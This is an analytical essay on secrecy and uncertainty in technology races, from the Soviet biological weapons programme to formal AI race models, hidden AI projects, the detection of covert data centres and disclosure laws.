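In 1979 an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory, led Western governments to suspect that the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons programme. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The suspicion remained unproven for ten years. Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe American intelligence on the programme as poor throughout the 1970s and only slightly better in the 1980s.

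The breakthrough came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and revealed the scale of the programme. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, dates his defection to late October, while Zilinskas puts it in March.

The American and British ambassadors protested in Moscow on 14 May 1990. Internal documents published by Hoffman show that Soviet ministers discussed what to admit and decided to continue the cover-up. That January, the defence minister had opposed exchanging information with the Americans because it would contradict earlier denials. The day after the protest, the official responsible for the arms industry sent President Gorbachev a selective account of the programme, so even Gorbachev may not have known its true extent. Western experts visited in January 1991 and left more suspicious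 than before. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted the programme in 1992, but later Russian governments have denied it.

Secrecy had thus protected the Soviet programme for nearly two decades after the expansion. In the lottery contest, A spends more when it discovers that an equal rival is active. But the United States and Britain responded with protests and demands for inspections and did not start offensive programmes of their own, partly because they had already decided that biological weapons had little military use. They could also invoke a treaty, an option that the contest models leave out.

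### The programmes missing from the record

Historians can study these cases only because the secrets came out. The Allies learned the truth about the German project by conquering the country. The West learned about the Soviet programme from a defector, and more evidence emerged when the Soviet Union collapsed. Programmes that stayed hidden are missing from the record, including those that governments abandoned before anyone noticed them.

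The programmes that historians know about are therefore unlikely to be typical. If every secret programme had a 5% chance of exposure in each year it ran, one that lasted twenty years would have a 64% chance of being exposed, compared with 14% for one that lasted three. Large programmes are probably over-represented too, since they have more staff who might defect and more laboratories where an accident could happen. A historian who judged from known cases would overestimate how long secret programmes usually last and how often they are exposed.

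The record also leaves out cases in which a government armed itself against a rival and never learned whether that rival existed, and there may be many of these. If the war had ended with a negotiated peace and no Allied access to German laboratories, historians might still be arguing about how close Germany came to a bomb. Estimating the average effect of such uncertainty would require knowing about these unresolved cases, as well as comparable ones in which governments knew from the start whether they had a rival.

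## Hidden programmes and undisclosed labs in AI development

The companies at the front of AI development know most of their rivals by name. They know much less about what those rivals have built but not released, and they cannot be sure that no government is running an unannounced project. Hidden progress at a known lab leaves its competitors unsure how strong it is, while an unannounced project leaves them unsure how many rivals they have. Formal models of AI races deal almost entirely with strength. Unlike the contest models, however, they include the possibility that a team can go faster by taking less care, and that everyone may suffer if something goes wrong.

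### Races in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each losing team, where e is the teams' enmity towards each other. A disaster is worth 0 to every team, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for the losing teams as a disaster. When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on precautions.

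In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams choose the same safety, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth es. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases it would have won anyway, which are one in n. The gain and the loss balance when

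s = μ/(en),

or the team takes full precautions if this exceeds 1.

In the second version, each team knows only its own capability, and in the third, each team knows the capabilities of all the teams. This table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
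| 5 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak cuts corners because it will probably lose otherwise. When all capabilities are known, the leader cuts corners if the second-best team is close behind. In this model, both kinds of knowledge are at least as dangerous as complete ignorance. Which kind is worse depends on enmity and μ, as the first and third rows show.

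Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it slightly when teams know only their own capability. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that version, and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the competitor with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. How much a lead raises a state's chance of winning depends on the race's decisiveness (m). A state ahead by 0.1 wins 52% of the time at m = 1, 65% at m = 6 and 73% at m = 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners improves a state's odds more.

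States that learn each other's capabilities compete less if they are far apart, but sacrifice safety to win if they are close. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main numerical example, where capabilities range from 0 to 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) is above about 6, and safer when it is below. They expect decisiveness to be low early in a field's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high near the end. If they are right, openness about capabilities helps at first and becomes dangerous later.

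Both papers model uncertainty about capability. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every team knows how many teams are competing, and in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, each of the two states knows that the other is racing.

### If the rival may not exist

A brief search for AI race models from 2025 and 2026 found none in which the number of rivals, or the presence of one, is unknown. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) comes closest in one respect, because its firms' internal capabilities become visible only after a delay, when they are deployed. It also describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms respond to news of each other's progress and cannot restart once they stop. Both models are again about hidden progress.

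The simplest version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, which assumes no knowledge of capabilities, is easy to extend. The figures below are original calculations with μ = 1 and e = 1.

Suppose there are either two or six teams, with equal probability. Cutting corners improves a team's odds of winning by the same ε/μ whether it has one rival or five. Its average chance of winning is one in four, weighted by the probabilities a participant would assign to the two cases. Each team therefore chooses a safety level of 0.25, as it would if it knew there were four teams. In a lottery contest, by contrast, the same uncertainty reduces effort below its level with four known teams.

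Announcing the number of teams lowers the average chance of disaster from 75% to 67%. Teams choose a precaution level of 0.50 when they know there are two of them and 0.17 when they know there are six. The average falls because teams that learn there are only two become much more careful, while teams that learn there are six have few precautions left to give up.

Disclosure has the opposite effect if team A is certain to race but its only possible rival, B, may not exist. As in the earlier hidden-rival example, B knows about A, but A knows only the probability that B is racing.

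| Chance that B is racing | A's safety, B hidden | B's safety if racing, B hidden | Chance of disaster, B hidden | Chance of disaster, B visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.82 | 6% | 25% |
| 75% | 0.82 | 0.70 | 24% | 38% |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.56 | 42% | 45% |

When the odds that B is racing are even, A takes full precautions, because half of the time it would be risking a disaster with no rival to beat. B then needs to cut its own safety only a little to win two races out of three. If A can see that B is racing, both cut their safety to 0.50.

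Secrecy protects much less when A is nearly sure that it has a rival. If A puts the chance of a rival at 90%, it chooses a safety level of 0.60 and so runs a 40% risk of disaster even if B is absent. Proof that B was absent would eliminate that risk.

The results are sensitive to μ. If μ were 2, two teams would take full precautions in every case and secrecy would not matter. The calculation is best read as a counterexample to the claims that uncertainty about rivals always makes a race more dangerous or always makes it safer.

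### Known labs with hidden progress

An AI lab can hide its progress without hiding its existence. Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, told the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that outsiders could not try out Mythos, a new model from the American company Anthropic. He said China would have to steal the model to learn what it can do. Nobody doubted that Anthropic was in the race, so the secrecy hid only its strength. The secrecy also gave rivals another reason to steal, which neither race model includes.

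Outsiders can also know where a data centre is without knowing whose models run there. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes a warning from Epoch AI, a research organisation that maps these sites, that even a perfect analysis of a building may not show who uses it or how much. AI companies rent computing power from larger firms, sometimes on secret terms.

China's most capable models could become harder to assess. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes three ways a Chinese equivalent of Mythos might appear. In the first, the developer releases it with little interference. In the second, ministries get it first, then trusted companies, and the public later gets partial access. In the third, it stays inside laboratories and ministries, and outsiders hear only rumours. The third case would begin as hidden progress at a known lab, but if the state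 then moved the work to a new organisation, other countries might no longer know how many projects there were.

### Suspected state programmes

There is little public evidence of secret state projects to build frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. Some reports describe secret spending or hardware instead. OECD's *US Approves $9 Billion for AI Chips Amid National Security Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press reports, describes a secret funding package to help agencies such as the CIA and the National Security Agency acquire advanced chips. It also mentions that these agencies depend on Anthropic's models. An agency may want chips to run another developer's model, so the purchase would not show that it was building its own.

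OODA Loop's *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West* repeats a Reuters report on a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. In early 2025, engineers there completed a prototype machine for making advanced chips. It filled nearly a whole factory floor and was already being tested when Reuters reported on it. The project concerned chip-making tools, not AI models, but it suggests a large technical effort can make real progress before the public hears of it.

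The evidence for a hidden Chinese AI project is weaker. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster speculates that a military complex near the capital could conceal an AI data centre. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that performs at least as well as people in all kinds of mental work.) He says there is no public evidence of large AI computing facilities there, but adds that a government committed to a covert project would try to hide such evidence. Finding nothing should therefore barely change his estimate of how likely the project is, as with the Soviet officers who toured American laboratories in 1991.

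Officials disagree about what to assume. The Washington Times (2025) reports that Michael Kuiken, a member of the commission that heard Lohn, assumed that China's best work was "behind the curtain" and said, "We should assume that at all times." This rule resembles the pessimism of contestants who cannot assign probabilities to the number of rivals they face. Because the assumption stays the same whatever the evidence, it cannot help anyone decide when to slow down.

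In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, says that Chinese leaders are less focused on AGI than Americans are. The article adds that the Chinese state has directed computing power towards specific applications, and it quotes the analyst Sheehan as saying that China's leading companies are much shorter of money. These informed judgements about motives and means make a very large secret Chinese project less likely but do not rule out a smaller one.

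### What a large secret project would give away

Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that the United States could assemble computing power equal to about 27 million Nvidia H100 chips for a national AI project. At roughly one kilowatt per chip, these would draw 27 gigawatts, more than the output of twenty large nuclear reactors. A government could hardly keep a project of that size secret, so the uncertainty is about smaller ones.

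*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares methods of finding hidden data centres of different sizes. Analysts can usually recognise sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts or more, in satellite images, mainly by their cooling equipment. Detection is much less reliable for smaller sites. In one test, a computer program identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four of the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the 10-megawatt threshold rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

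Those figures are for sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a government could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

Chip sales give a different kind of evidence, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips and their main components. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world and traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners, and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Knowing who owns the chips does not reveal where they are, and the large sites that Epoch AI had mapped held only 15% of all the chips.

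Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace most of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit is loose because a million chips in one place would draw about a gigawatt, a hundred times the level at which satellite detection becomes reliable, and missing chips are more likely to be scattered among many owners than held in one secret building.

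Electricity records can help investigators identify possible sites of secret AI development. Unlike most commercial buildings, a large AI data centre draws a lot of power at a steady rate day and night. But there are an estimated 335 to 1,325 ordinary data centres above 10 megawatts (70% confidence interval), and some factories and cryptocurrency mines show a similar pattern. Investigators would still need other evidence to tell which site was training a secret model.

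The people working on a secret AI project are harder to hide than their number suggests, because any one of them may talk. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* calls people the leakiest part of any security project and notes that the Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 at its peak. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists spies, whistleblowers, accidental leaks and interviews among the ways to gain confidence that no secret development is under way. Some proposals would also track where AI researchers work, because it would be a warning sign if several leading specialists left public view at once. This evidence is qualitative, and it is weaker for smaller projects because fewer people know about them.

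Methods for finding hidden AI facilities work better together. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes using satellite images and public information to choose suspicious sites, then sending inspectors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* similarly treats images as an independent check on permits and company statements, but not as sufficient on their own. But inspections need the host's consent. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without the other side's cooperation.

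The most specific estimate of how much computing power a country could hide comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has described a possible deal between the United States and China. A reader's comment on the group's *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the estimate. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal, and both sides were competent, China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the plan, says investigators could track down about 98.5% of existing chips. Both figures assume a closely monitored agreement, which does not exist. The group also reports substantial uncertainty and says its members' intuitions about covert projects differed.

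A search that finds nothing lowers the chance of a large secret project much more than the chance of a small one, because small projects are harder to detect. In an invented example, an analyst gives a 10% chance to a large secret project, 10% to a small one and 80% to none. A search would find the large project 95% of the time and the small one 20% of the time. If it finds nothing, the chance of a large project falls to 0.6%, while the chance of a small one falls only to 9%.

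The remaining suspicion is therefore mostly about weak rivals, as long as computing power determines strength. But Koopmanschap and Barten note that better algorithms keep reducing the computing power a dangerous capability requires, so a site too small to matter today could matter in a few years.

### Rules that make developers identify themselves

The European Union's AI Act requires some developers to disclose that they are competing. Since August 2025, they have had to notify the European Commission of any general-purpose model that poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will. The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of these models, subject to the protection of trade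 secrets.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and WXXI News reports that developers must register from November 2026. As of early October 2026, the register has therefore provided no new information.

These laws apply to companies that want to do business openly, most of which their competitors already know about. The EU's rules cover models that developers place on the European market and largely exclude models used only for research before release. They also exempt systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes. New York cannot compel a foreign government to join its register. Such lists can confirm that a company is competing but cannot rule out unlisted rivals.

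Each entry on the EU list names a model that used an enormous amount of computing power, so rivals learn something about the developer's strength as well as the number of developers listed. Results about announcing only the number of competitors therefore do not apply directly to the list.

The United States and China may exchange some information. Axios reported in September 2026 that they had agreed to an AI dialogue, and the US government also announced a channel for reporting AI incidents. But a government has a reason not to report an accident in an undisclosed project, because the report would reveal the project. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, stresses that Chinese and American experts still talk seriously about AI risks, but they can do that without listing anyone's projects.

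Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that neither the American nor the Chinese government has one body with clear authority to evaluate frontier models and negotiate about them. The American evaluation process is voluntary and contested, and in China many ministries, agencies and military bodies have a stake. Without such institutions, the essay argues, an endorsement by the two leaders produces "a channel rather than a process". Even a sincere official might not know of every project on their own side, as may have been true of Gorbachev and the Soviet biological weapons programme.

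### Where AI departs from contest theory

Most results about an unknown number of contestants assume that the contestants are all alike, but AI developers are unequal. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) points to American limits on China's supply of advanced chips, although the company competes with Chinese developers and has an interest in those limits. Fu and colleagues showed that secrecy can raise total effort instead of lowering it when contestants value the prize differently. A large gap can also discourage a weak rival from taking risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a laggard holds back from using a risky technology unless it catches up, provided that it is not very capable or the two sides are only moderately hostile.

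The theory also assumes that everyone agrees on the odds that others are competing. AI developers and governments have to guess those odds, and their guesses differ. AI Prospects' *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that even within one government, military planners, intelligence analysts, scientists and politicians judge uncertainty differently, so that one side's reasonable precaution looks like aggression to the other. If A thinks B is 90% likely to be racing, B thinks A is certain of it, and neither knows the other's estimate, the equilibria above do not describe what they will do. This assumption probably fits AI worst, because there has been no long series of similar races from which anyone could learn the odds.

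Whether there is a single prize depends on what the competitors want. Several AI companies can sell models at the same time, and the second-best still earns money. A government that expects the first powerful AI to bring lasting military dominance sees something closer to a winner-takes-all contest. Armstrong and colleagues' model captures part of this difference through enmity, which is how much a team minds a rival winning. With two teams, μ = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 raises safety from 0.50 to 1.00. A commercial race may therefore become more dangerous when governments come to see it as a contest for power, even if no new rival appears.

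AI development also has many rounds, and developers respond to what happened in the last one. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played companies racing for technological supremacy. Each player had exactly one known competitor and chose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds, and ten on average. Players who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development, an effect that cannot appear in a model where everyone chooses only once.

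*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had AI language models play similar games with two to five players. Their behaviour did not change steadily as the group grew, and it varied with the model and its assigned persona. The paper calls its results exploratory, and the behaviour of language models is weak evidence about governments. Neither experiment hid the number of players.

Repeated rounds of a contest can also reveal a hidden rival. A company that wants customers must eventually release a product, which ends the uncertainty about whether it is competing, but a state programme does not need customers and could stay hidden through many rounds.

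The largest difference between an AI race and the contest models is that speed in an AI race can endanger outsiders, while effort in the models burdens only the contestant who makes it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of an AI system to avoid falling behind a rival. A theorem showing that contestants spend less when they are unsure how many rivals they have does not show that they take more care, since a laboratory could save money by cutting its safety staff.

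The loser of a race can also cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend their model to a race in which the loser's tests also create risk, and find that both sides then take less care, because each relies partly on the other's precautions. A hidden programme could thus be dangerous even if it had no chance of winning, much as the anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk endangered people living nearby.

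### When openness calms a race, and when it does the opposite

Openness helps most when it shows that there is little competition. A government that is almost certain it has a rival, when none exists, takes pointless risks, and it would stop if it had credible evidence that there was no rival. Satellite images and chip records could provide part of that evidence for large projects, but not for small ones.

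Disclosure can also help when rivals are far apart and a small lead does not decide the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the missile race of the late 1950s as an example. Soviet leaders boasted about their long-range missiles without offering proof, the US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built rapidly. By 1961 the United States had 40 such missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the build-up. But the United States kept building after it learned the truth and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so mistaken fear of being behind explains the start of the race better than its later growth.

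Knowing who is racing and where they stand may also make a bargain possible. *The IAEA Solution* studies pacts in which a laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Whether such a pact holds depends on the gap between leader and laggard. Two countries would have less reason to keep it if either suspected that the other, or a third country, had a project the pact did not cover.

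Openness increases the danger when it confirms the existence of a rival that others had doubted. In the calculation with even odds, being able to see whether B is racing raises the chance of disaster from 6% to 25%. The chance rises only if the rivals are hostile enough, and cutting corners helps enough in the race, that both give up precautions once they know about each other.

News about a rival's strength is dangerous when it shows that the race is close. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, President Eisenhower, who had not treated speed as a priority, gave the American satellite project new urgency. The United States launched its own four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast this with South Africa, which kept its nuclear weapons programme hidden and did not provoke rivals into a race. They chose these examples to fit their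 model, and other differences between the cases could explain the outcomes.

A lab that keeps its model's abilities secret gives rivals a reason to imagine the worst or to steal the model. The lab could reduce that temptation by letting a trusted evaluator describe those abilities in broad terms, but a close competitor might learn from the description that it had almost caught up.

Timing makes a disclosure rule hard to design. If Emery-Xu and colleagues are right that races become more decisive as a technology matures, governments would want labs to be open about their capabilities early and less open later. They cannot easily make that switch, because rivals who have seen several years of published results can estimate where a lab stands after it stops publishing, and may read its silence as a sign that it is close to winning.
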